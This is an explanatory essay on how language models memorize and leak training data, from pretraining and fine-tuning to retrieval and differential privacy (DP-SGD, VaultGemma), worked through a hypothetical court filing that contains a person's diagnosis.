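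The owner of a page can make its use in training easier to detect by adding a copyright trap before publication. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) proposes hiding a made-up sequence in the page and later testing whether a model gives that sequence an unusually high probability. Sequences generated in the same way but kept private provide good controls, which are otherwise hard to find. If the owner generates 1,000 sequences and publishes one at random, a model that never trained on the published one has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first.

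A trap that the model saw only once is still weak evidence that it trained on the document, as in Shilov and colleagues' earlier experiment with sequences hidden in books. The owner would need to repeat the trap many times, and deduplication might then remove the copies. Traps have to be in place before a crawler copies the document, so they can't help with a filing that is already online. A lawyer also couldn't realistically hide meaningless text in a court motion.

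The docket site is better placed than the party to use either method, because it controls thousands of pages. If the site showed that a model had trained on its collection, that could raise the prior probability that the model had trained on this filing from 1% to, say, 50%. It would not prove that the model had trained on the filing, since the developer might have used only some of the pages. But with a 50% prior, a positive result from the test in the base-rate example would be right 83% of the time instead of 5%.

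## Whether fine-tuning on user data changes the risk

The filing could also reach a model after pretraining. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its case files, or the party might paste the filing into a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and developers often make several passes over them. These datasets can hold many records from one person, and the model may get little or no training on other text afterward.

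The filing's 3,000 tokens make up 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a 15-trillion-token corpus and 3 × 10⁻⁴ of a 10-million-token fine-tuning dataset, a share 1.5 million times as large. The risk doesn't rise by the same factor, because one pass over either dataset exposes the model to the filing once. In the one-step formula, the filing's own effect depends on its gradient, the learning rate and the batch size, not on the amount of other data.

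The size of the dataset matters more for how much the model forgets afterwards. One fine-tuning pass over 10 million tokens, in batches of 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, takes about 76 steps, so at most 76 steps follow the model's last exposure to the filing. A pretraining pass over 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 4 million, takes 3.75 million steps. Chang and colleagues fitted a forgetting line on which about 60% of the peak gain remains after 100 steps and none after 25,000. The fine-tuned model would therefore keep most of its gain on the filing, while the pretrained model would keep some only if the filing came near the end of training. This estimate is rough because the line comes from pretraining and the gain faded faster with smaller batches.

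### From one copy to fifty

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how extraction rises with the number of copies. They inserted e-mail addresses and phone numbers, each with some preceding text, into a dataset of 75,000 ordinary examples. Each value appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights for three epochs, so the models saw even a value with one copy three times. Then they gave each model the preceding text and checked whether its greedy output contained the value.

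At ten copies, Gemma 2 2B produced 88.1% of the values and Llama 3.2 1B produced 64.4%, while the other two models produced almost none. At 50 copies, one of those two produced 61.7%, and the other, VaultGemma, which Google had pretrained with differential privacy, produced 45.8%.

Because each group contained different values, some of the rise could have come from the values themselves. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues inserted the same 50 values into Gemma 2's data at five different frequencies:

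| Copies | Exposures over three epochs | Values extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 36% |
| 10 | 30 | 90% |
| 20 | 60 | 95% |
| 50 | 150 | 98% |

A result of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. In the larger experiment, the published totals imply that Gemma 2 produced the right value in at least 28 of 1,050 trials (about 3%) with one or two copies. Some of these may be guesses, since an e-mail address often contains a name given in the prompt.

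Thirty exposures in this experiment had roughly the same effect as 16 in Hubble's pretraining, where the 8-billion-weight model scored close to 100% on biographies when the prompt gave all the text before a fact. But ten copies made up more than one in 10,000 of Noor and colleagues' training examples, while 16 copies of a short biography made up less than one ten-millionth of Hubble's 100 billion tokens. The models and training methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but these results suggest that the number of exposures matters far more than the share of the data.

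Noor and colleagues also tested whether membership scores could predict which values a model would reveal. Among values the models had trained on, the loss separated extracted from unextracted ones with an AUC of only 0.69, and a newer score that looks for memorization in short stretches of text had an AUC of 0.54. In a related set of fine-tuning runs, that newer score had separated training values from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96 for several models. A score that identifies training data almost perfectly can therefore be almost useless for predicting which people's details a model will reveal.

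### Training a small part of the model

Noor and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and common way to fine-tune. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that training changes:

W = W₀ + α · B · A

Here α is a scaling constant. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the number in W₀.

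Fine-tuning on user data makes a very large difference under some tests. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, using only tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction was wrong. The score is the sum of the increases in the true tokens' log probabilities divided by the sum of the decreases. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a surname in the text from 0.001 to 0.004 and lowers that of another missed token from 0.2 to 0.15. The increase is 1.39, the decrease is 0.29 and the score is 4.8, which suggests that the model trained on the text.

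The models were fine-tuned on short extracts from news articles, and the test was set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen extracts as training data. The table shows the share of training extracts it caught.

| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

If the party initially saw a one-in-three chance that a firm had used the filing, a flag from the small GPT-2 would raise it to about 98% after full fine-tuning but only to 43% after LoRA. The test is much stronger here than in pretraining partly because the tester has the exact model from before fine-tuning. It also improves on earlier attacks. On encyclopedia text, it caught 66.3% of training extracts at the same error rate, while a method from Fu and colleagues (2024), which trains a comparison model on text the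 target generates, caught 17.5%.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found a similar gap in what models generate. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on recent scientific papers for ten epochs, with up to 20 copies of each paper, then generated 1,000 texts from each model without a prompt from the papers. When they trained all the weights with 20 copies, a plagiarism detector flagged more than half of the texts as paraphrases. With LoRA, it flagged almost none at any number of copies.

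The fully fine-tuned models in Wang and Li's tests also performed best on the task, so LoRA may have memorized less partly because it had learned less of everything. This weakens the case for LoRA as a privacy measure. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained each version of Pythia 1B to a similar loss on new text. They then ran a stronger membership test, comparing the target model with a second model fine-tuned in the same way on other records. Without differential privacy, the test's AUC on chat dialogues was 0.86 for LoRA and 1.00 for full fine-tuning. On books, code and e-mails like those in Pythia's pretraining data, it was 1.00 for both. LoRA looked safe on the same dialogues only under a weaker test, which used just the original Pythia for comparison and had an AUC of 0.51.

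Extraction results depend on what text the attacker already has. Wang and Li sampled at random, with no target, and got almost nothing from LoRA models. Noor and colleagues prompted their models with the text that preceded each value. In two of their four models, they recovered most of the values that appeared ten times in the training data.

By a rough calculation, a small adapter can still hold one person's document. In Marek and colleagues' set-up, LoRA trained about 1 million weights. At Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight, which may not hold for adapters, those weights can store 3.6 million bits. A 10-million-token dataset carries about 29 million bits at a loss of 2 nats per token, so the adapter can't store all of it. But the filing needs only 8,700 bits, so about 400 documents of that size would fit.

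Training fewer weights doesn't always reduce memorization. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah et al., 2022) compared models that predicted text equally well and found by far the most memorization in those with only the last layer trained. Wang and Li found almost none with a similar method, but they also trained the last two transformer blocks and used a plagiarism detector instead of membership tests. The studies disagree about which method is safest largely because they measure different outcomes and only some hold the model's quality fixed.

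Even the way the training program arranges the text can affect how much a model memorizes. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), joining several examples into one long sequence reduced memorization with LoRA so sharply that the experiment no longer worked.

### Which texts an audit should insert

An audit that inserts canaries can miss memorization if the canaries are hard for the model to learn. Panda and colleagues (2025) proposed canaries made from pairs of tokens that never occur together in the data. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) applied their audit to a small GPT-2 fine-tuned with differential privacy, and got informative results when fine-tuning updated all the weights, but not always when it used LoRA.

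Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used more natural canaries. To make them, they had a Gemma 3 model write office e-mails at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes sampling more random, so the canaries ranged from plausible e-mails to near gibberish. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 on the Enron e-mails with these canaries mixed in.

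With ten copies of each canary and a LoRA rank of 4, the most natural canaries were the easiest to detect. At rank 64, much stranger text was the easiest to detect, and when all the weights changed, even random tokens were easy to detect. Extraction, which required the 12-billion-weight model to complete the last 10 of 60 tokens, worked best with fairly natural canaries. The filing's account of the illness is unusual but written in ordinary English, so it is closer to those canaries than to random tokens.

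Mitchell and colleagues also tested canaries that appeared only once in the data, using a 1-billion-weight model trained for about five passes. Training added some noise, but too little to give a useful privacy guarantee. For the best canaries, the test could catch 75% of those in the training data while wrongly flagging 25% of those that weren't. A flag would then raise the chance that a canary was in the data from one in three to 60%. The test did worse on real Enron e-mails used as canaries, which suggests that one copy and a few passes leave a weaker signal for typical private text than for the best canaries.

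A company might keep its fine-tuned model secret and publish only text that the model generates, for instance as artificial data for other researchers. That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 e-mails from a fine-tuned model and trained a second model on them. When the original data contained ten copies of each canary, the second model completed some of them much more often than canaries that weren't in that data. Text from the original data can therefore leak through the generated e-mails, even to someone with no access to the first model.

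### What the model learns to produce

A fine-tuning example usually has an input and a target output. If a law firm trains a model to draft motions, each motion is a target, and training makes its words more probable. If the firm trains a model to sort motions by type, the motion is only the input and the target is a label. When the training program computes the loss on the target alone, the sorting model is never scored on predicting the motion's words.

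Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the second case with private German hospital records. They trained models for 10 to 25 epochs to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries, then gave them 50 tokens of a record and checked whether the models produced the person's name that came next.

For the smallest Llama model, greedy decoding gave one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number fell from 13 to 8, and for Gemma 3 12B from 51 to 40. Before fine-tuning, the models had never trained on these private records, so they presumably inferred the names from context or guessed common ones. A study that tested only the fine-tuned models would have counted many such guesses as leaks. The smallest Llama model did leak more after fine-tuning when the prompt also gave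 the first letter of the name, with correct answers rising from 25 to 91.

Szep and colleagues found that a name's frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models produced it, which seems to contradict the steep rise that Noor and colleagues measured. But Noor and colleagues controlled the number of copies and trained the models to produce the values. In Szep and colleagues' hospital records, many of the most frequent names were in page headers unrelated to the task, and the models memorized those only at a learning rate about ten times as high. Repetition matters much less if the training doesn't reward the model for predicting the repeated text.

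The fine-tuning task affects memorization even when the text is in the training target. According to Wang and Li's summary, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found much more memorization after fine-tuning for summaries and dialogue than for classification, reading comprehension or translation. The models were small and are now old, but the order makes sense because summaries and replies, unlike labels, can copy long stretches of the source.

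Chatbot developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A filing in the prompt is again an input, not text the model is trained to produce. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found models mostly retained text memorized in fine-tuning through this stage, and found little evidence that they memorized the data used in the stage itself. This evidence is limited, given that the stage may now use large numbers of conversations.

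### Recognising a person instead of a document

The employer has no copy of the filing to test, but may have plenty of the party's e-mails. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed that other writing by the same person can be enough to tell whether a developer fine-tuned a model on that person's data. Their score is

T = (1/m) · Σ log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

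The sum runs over m texts by the person that were not in the fine-tuning data. p(x) is the fine-tuned model's probability for a text, and p₀(x) is the original model's. A high average means fine-tuning made this person's kind of writing more probable.

"User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models" fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights on three datasets and tested whether an attacker could tell whose text was in the fine-tuning data. The attack's AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.88 for people in the Enron e-mails, 0.66 for news sites and 0.56 for Reddit users. With only a single e-mail from the person, the AUC for Enron was still 0.73. The Enron data had only 136 people, compared with 5,194 Reddit users, so each person wrote a large share of the text, and e-mails contain names and signatures.

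Here again, the test scored well on average but missed most people whose data was used when the cutoff kept false alarms low. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of people, the Enron test caught only 4.4% of those whose e-mails were in the data. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5%, it caught 27.9%.

Kandpal and colleagues also made artificial users by adding a shared phrase to all of one user's documents. On the news data, a shared phrase of five tokens raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.69. Reducing each artificial user's contribution from 100 documents to five lowered the AUC from 0.77 to almost chance. One filing would therefore reveal very little about its author in this way, but years of chats or office e-mails might reveal more. The harm can be serious when the dataset is sensitive. If a clinic fine-tuned a model only on messages from patients with a rare disease, anyone who recognised a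 patient's style in the model would learn that patient's diagnosis without extracting any text.

Using a larger model didn't improve the test. The AUC on the news data was 0.653 for the model with 1.3 billion weights and 0.658 for the small model. The larger model predicted text better both for people in the data and for people outside it, so the gap between the two groups barely changed.

### When new training exposes old data

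Fine-tuning can also change what a model reveals about its pretraining data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three chat models to answer about 1,000 obscure factual questions, none of which contained personal data. Before and after this training, they gave each model the names of 200 Enron employees and asked for their e-mail addresses, excluding any address that followed a standard pattern, such as first name, dot, surname. They also asked the models simply to list any Enron addresses.

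| Model | Correct addresses out of 200, before | After | Real addresses listed without a name, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

DeepSeek refused as often after training as before, so a drop in refusals can't explain its gain. Zhang and Mireshghallah think that training the models to recall obscure facts gave them better access to information they had already learned. Like the employer's attack, this one starts with only a name. The largest model revealed the most information.

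The size of the effect is less certain. The table uses the checkpoint at which recall peaked, which tends to make the increase look larger. To check whether the model was guessing, the researchers also asked for 100 invented addresses, and it produced none of them. But those addresses ended in arbitrary two-digit numbers, which makes them harder to guess than a real address built from a nickname or middle initial. The Enron e-mails are also on many websites, so although the experiment shows that later training can make memorized data easier to extract, it doesn't show this for a document seen once.

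Older studies suggest that this effect depends on whether the starting model is a chat model. *Memorization* (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 70B and asked them to continue books. The chat version reproduced almost nothing at first, but after fine-tuning on 500 or more samples, it reproduced much more of five books. The base version, which had no chat training, hardly changed. Chat training seems to have hidden the text without erasing it, and fine-tuning partly undid that. Nasr and colleagues' second attack on ChatGPT worked in much the same way.

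The fine-tuning data may not even need to resemble the text that the model reproduces. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe a separate 2026 study of copyright, in which fine-tuning models to expand plot summaries led them to reproduce verbatim passages from books by authors who were not in the fine-tuning data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that measurements of this effect should count only text from the earlier training, because a model's repetition of its fine-tuning data is not evidence of what it had memorized before.

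Fine-tuning a base model can instead make its training data harder to extract. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), about 30% of the code samples extracted from the original models were no longer extractable after three epochs of fine-tuning. One model's extraction rate for software licences fell from 68.55% to 6.45%. The same fine-tuning may therefore overwrite text in a base model but restore access to it in a chat model, so a developer can't assume either result without testing.

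### One person's data and another's

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied how one person's data affects what a model reveals about other people. They put e-mail addresses from the Enron collection into encyclopedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two newer models on it. At regular points in training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages and looked for the addresses in its output. Lukas and colleagues (2023) had formally defined this kind of extraction and tested defences against it, but only for models that had finished training.

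A language model may not produce an email address just after training on it, but may do so later, after training on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses. Names in the later text were usually the trigger. For example, a model that had trained on an address containing "mccarthy" might start to produce it after training on text that mentioned other people called McCarthy. When the researchers removed later passages that shared a name with the address and repeated that part of training, the model no longer produced 167 of 177 such addresses.

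Adding people's addresses to the dataset made models reveal more of the addresses already in it. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models from the same starting point, for three epochs each, on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses. With random sampling, the model trained on half the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. The increase was partly because there were more addresses to find, but the models also revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of the addresses from the first 10%, even though those people's data had not changed.

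Guessing could explain part of this increase. As a model trains on more addresses, it learns their format and probably writes them more often, so it has more chances to combine a common first name and surname correctly. A correct guess may harm the person concerned as much as a memorized address would, but it is weaker evidence of memorization.

When Borkar and colleagues deleted from the training data every address the model had output, then retrained it from the same starting point, the same prompts extracted new addresses. They had to repeat this four times before the prompts extracted no more. Removing a random 10% of addresses exposed more new ones than retraining on unchanged data did. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities, so it had probably been close to outputting them.

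For the party, a test on the day of release can therefore go out of date. If the developer later trains the model on the judge's opinion, or on another case involving someone with the same surname, the model might begin to reveal details it had not revealed before. The next version might also reveal new details if another litigant has their own filing removed. These experiments used e-mail addresses, whose parts occur in many other texts. Nobody has tested whether the same would happen with a diagnosis, which shares no such parts with the patient's name.

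### Private models, shared models and stored documents

The risk rises most clearly in a private fine-tune, such as a law firm's model of its own case files. Suppose the motion appears once in the firm's data and the firm trains for three epochs. Noor and colleagues' results suggest that someone who supplied the text just before a short detail would get the detail between 0% and a few per cent of the time, at least from models with 1 or 2 billion weights fine-tuned with LoRA. If the same detail appeared ten times across drafts, exhibits and e-mails, the chance could be close to zero or close to 90%, depending on the model. A membership test could work much better than in pretraining, where even the ideal comparison caught under 10% of documents seen once. But fewer people can usually query a private model, and many of them may already have access to the files. If the firm offers the model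 to its clients, however, one client could extract another's details.

In a shared chatbot, many more people can send prompts, but each conversation is a small part of a much larger dataset. If the developer mixes conversations into a long training run and uses each one once, the risk is close to that for a document in pretraining. If the developer trains on a small, selected set of conversations for several epochs at the end, the risk is closer to that for the private model. The dataset may also contain more copies of the motion than the party expects. Suppose the party pastes in the motion and asks six questions about it, and the developer turns each answer into a separate training example that includes the whole conversation before it. The dataset then holds six copies of the motion. All six are inputs, though, so the risk is lower if the developer computes the loss only on the answers.

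Whether a provider trains on a user's conversations depends first on its terms. In late 2025, OpenAI and Google could train on consumers' chats unless the user changed a setting, and Anthropic had begun asking consumers to choose whether to allow it. All three excluded business customers' conversations by default. OpenAI and Anthropic also said they took steps to reduce or obscure personal information before training. Companies revise these terms, so a user has to check the current setting for each product. Opting out can't remove a conversation from a model that has already trained on it.

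No published experiment shows how often a commercial chatbot reveals text from conversations it trained on. Outsiders don't know how many conversations a developer uses, how it filters them, how many passes it makes over them or which tokens count towards the loss. The best-controlled results on how the number of copies affects extraction come from models hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones. Zhang and Mireshghallah's results for a 671-billion-parameter model suggest that larger models may reveal more.

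Many products use documents without training on them. A retrieval system searches a store of files and copies relevant passages into the prompt, and a chatbot's memory feature does something similar with notes from earlier conversations. If the filing is in the prompt, the model can quote the diagnosis without having memorized it, just as OLMo 2 repeated about 70% of unseen texts when Cooper and colleagues asked it to. The risk depends on who can make the system retrieve the filing. One retrieval can reveal all of it, far more than anyone could usually extract from a model trained on it for a few epochs, but deleting the filing and any notes or copies made from it prevents further retrieval.

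A company chatbot that correctly states a litigant's diagnosis may have learned it in pretraining or fine-tuning, found it in a motion saved in a shared folder, or guessed it from the symptoms. The employer may not be able to tell which from the answer alone. To find out, a tester could turn off search and memory and ask again, then ask the model from before fine-tuning the same question and compare the answers.

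## What protects a single document

A developer can protect a document by changing how the model trains. The developer can also remove or edit the document before training, block its text in the model's answers, or try to undo its effect after training. Building better models may not solve the problem, because in some learning tasks a model can't be accurate without memorizing rare examples.

### Why accuracy can require memorization

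Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied programs that learn to label things, such as the animals in photographs. A program has memorized a label if it gets an example right after training on it, but probably would not have otherwise:

memorization = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

In Feldman's model, the data come from many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from below. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many appear only once in a dataset of n examples. If a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, the program will probably encounter it again, and remembering the one example will help. If it is far rarer, remembering the example is almost useless. The program can't tell from one example which case applies, so it has to memorize the example in both cases to do well.

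Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten labels, the best possible program is wrong about 15% of the time, and a program that doesn't fit those single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. In later image experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from the training data made the models significantly less accurate.

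A label is only a small part of an example. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) showed that some tasks require a model to retain nearly everything, including useless details. In one task, each subpopulation has its own random string of bits. A training example is the beginning of a string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped. The model is then given another damaged copy of the beginning of the string and has to predict the next bit. With only one example of a string, there is no way to tell which bit will be needed or which bits were flipped, so the model has to store almost all of them.

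The proof is about how much information the model holds, and doesn't show that anyone could extract it. But Brown and colleagues also attacked simple classifiers trained on artificial data for a related task. When an example was the only one from its subpopulation, they recovered over 97% of its bits on average.

A model needs to memorize less when it has more examples from the same group. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves that in one problem, the amount of information a model must memorize is inversely proportional to the number of such examples. In another, each extra example cuts that information to about a quarter of its previous amount.

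### Does the argument apply to a court filing?

A language model also predicts a label, which is the next token, but the filing differs from the examples in these proofs in several ways.

Brown and colleagues assume that one subpopulation reveals nothing about another, and they call this assumption a significant simplification for natural language. A model can learn how to write the filing's legal argument from thousands of other motions, but not the party's address or diagnosis. Those details, though, only help it predict text about the party, and there may be almost no such text.

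The proofs also apply only to models with close to the best possible accuracy on their data. Language models trained for one epoch are probably far from that accuracy on rare text. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one exposure lowered a document's loss by only about 1%. These models are useful even though they learn very little from most individual documents.

The theory therefore doesn't show that a model must have memorized the filing, but it does give a reason to expect models to memorize more rare text as developers push for accuracy on rare subjects. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. But according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the proofs extend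 to typical datasets.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training procedure M with some randomness in it is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes S,

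P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference. A larger ε allows the record more influence, and δ adds a small extra probability. S can be any event, such as the model producing a certain paragraph at least once in a million attempts. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows, even if they later query the model or examine its weights.

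The usual way to achieve this is a modified form of gradient descent called DP-SGD:

1. Put each record in the batch with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
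5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
6. After the last step, calculate the total ε and δ for the whole run.

Clipping limits how far surprising text can move the weights, and the noise hides the effect that remains. The calculation in the last step is needed because every batch that includes a record reveals a little more about it.

A mistake in that calculation can make the stated guarantee too strong. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* argues that many analyses ignore the division by batch size, which can reveal whether a record was present. Its tests of four published methods found more leakage than the usual analysis allows. The paper did not test VaultGemma, the private model described next. VaultGemma's developers use a comparison that blanks out a record instead of removing it, which keeps the dataset the same size and may avoid this problem.

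### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. With 1 billion weights, it was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, and no larger one appears to have followed. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained without differential privacy. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. If training used the whole dataset, each sequence appeared in about four batches on average.

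The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit. Across a billion weights, the noise vector is therefore about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient any one sequence can contribute. But half a million gradients add up where they agree, so the model can still learn grammar and widely repeated facts. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) says that noise inevitably outweighs the gradients in large private models, but that such models can still learn something useful.

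VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It protects one 1,024-token sequence, which may be part of a long document or several short documents joined together.

The developers also ran the standard discoverable-extraction test on about a million passages from the training data. They found no exact matches and no approximate matches, which allowed up to 10% of the text to differ. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some text. The sample was not limited to text that appeared only once, so the result suggests that much of the repeated text was also hard to extract. But the test used only one kind of prompt, and a million passages are too few to rule out rare cases.

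### What the guarantee means for the filing

Suppose a model trained without a certain sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing some passage. With ε = 2, training on the sequence can multiply that chance by at most e², or about 7.4, and then add δ, for a total of at most 7.5 in a billion.

The filing has 3,000 tokens, so it takes up at least three sequences. Applying the definition once for each of k sequences gives

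P(with the filing) ≤ e^(kε) · P(without it) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The table uses this formula for a passage that would otherwise have a one-in-a-billion chance.

| What the model trained on | Sequences | Maximum factor | Maximum chance of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of the filing | 1 | 7.4 | 7.5 in a billion |
| The filing, in three sequences | 3 | 403 | 1 in 2.4 million |
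| The filing, split across four | 4 | 2,981 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Two copies, three sequences each | 6 | 163,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Seven copies, three sequences each | 21 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | No useful limit |

The last row is possible because VaultGemma's developers repeated some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record. They used documents from most sources fewer than three times. The figures in the table are upper limits, and the true effect is probably much smaller.

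A 7.4-fold limit is not especially strict for a typical 50-token passage. One exposure made such a passage only about three times as probable, on average, in the ordinary training run that Banaei and colleagues studied. The advantage of differential privacy is that its limit applies to every sequence, including the unusual one that an ordinary model would have memorized in full.

The limit is much less useful for facts that are easy to guess. If a model that never saw the diagnosis would guess it from the symptoms 10% of the time, a model trained on the document with ε = 2 could guess it up to 74% of the time. For a surname that the first model would guess 0.1% of the time, the maximum is 0.7%.

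The same formula limits membership tests. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unseen sequences can correctly flag at most 7.4% of training sequences. But when documents each span three sequences, the formula allows a test to correctly flag almost all of them. So despite VaultGemma's guarantee, someone might be able to tell whether the whole filing was in the training data, even if they had almost no chance of extracting a long passage from it.

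Google researchers Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma* that the guarantee means the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, though it can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. If the judge's opinion and a newspaper also describe the party's illness, protecting each sequence separately may not keep the diagnosis private.

Sinha and McKenna suggest protecting all of a user's data as a single record when developers can tell which data belong to which user. A law firm could treat each client's case file as one record. Web text would be hard to group this way because nothing reliably links every page about the same person.

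### What private training costs

On standard tests, VaultGemma scores far below Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size. Its scores are closer to those of the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, released in 2019. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
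| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares VaultGemma with an ordinary model trained on the same data mixture, though with twice as many weights. Each model wrote encyclopedia articles on science topics, and the researchers checked the claims against the real articles. About 50% of the ordinary model's claims were correct, compared with 39.5% of VaultGemma's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before any of those articles existed.

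Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 epochs. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch to learn a fact, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, and VaultGemma did learn some common facts at ε = 2 with far more data, so these thresholds don't apply to every private model. But the results show that training that keeps a model from learning the party's diagnosis can also keep it from learning about a rare drug reaction that only one web page describes.

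A private model that hasn't learned a fact may make one up. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spread the models' probability over more tokens, and that the models tended to write false statements instead of leaving out facts they hadn't learned. If the employer asked about the party's health, such a model might give a false diagnosis.

Private training also takes more memory and time because it computes a separate gradient for each record, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out. The paper adds that DP-SGD protects against someone who has the model's weights, although users of a commercial chatbot normally see only its answers. Sinha and McKenna recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training would use for the same amount of computing. A company competing to build the most capable model would have to give up a lot of performance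 to train this way.

Using differential privacy only in fine-tuning takes less compute than using it throughout training. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes how Google is promoting this approach with the software it used for VaultGemma. It could protect a law firm's case files used in fine-tuning, but not text the model memorized in pretraining.

Private fine-tuning can also prevent the model from learning what the developer wanted to teach it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles that included new AI topics. The share of correct claims about those topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 33.8% with private fine-tuning at ε = 16. At ε = 8, it fell to 31.6%.

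Private pretraining, in turn, doesn't protect data that the model sees later, as Noor and colleagues' fine-tuning of VaultGemma showed.

### Removing or redacting the filing

Removing a document before training is the most reliable protection if the developer finds every copy. A model can't memorize text it wasn't trained on, though it may still guess some of the details. However, few people know that a crawler has copied a document about them before a company trains on it. Deduplication doesn't protect a document that appears only once, because it keeps one copy of each text.

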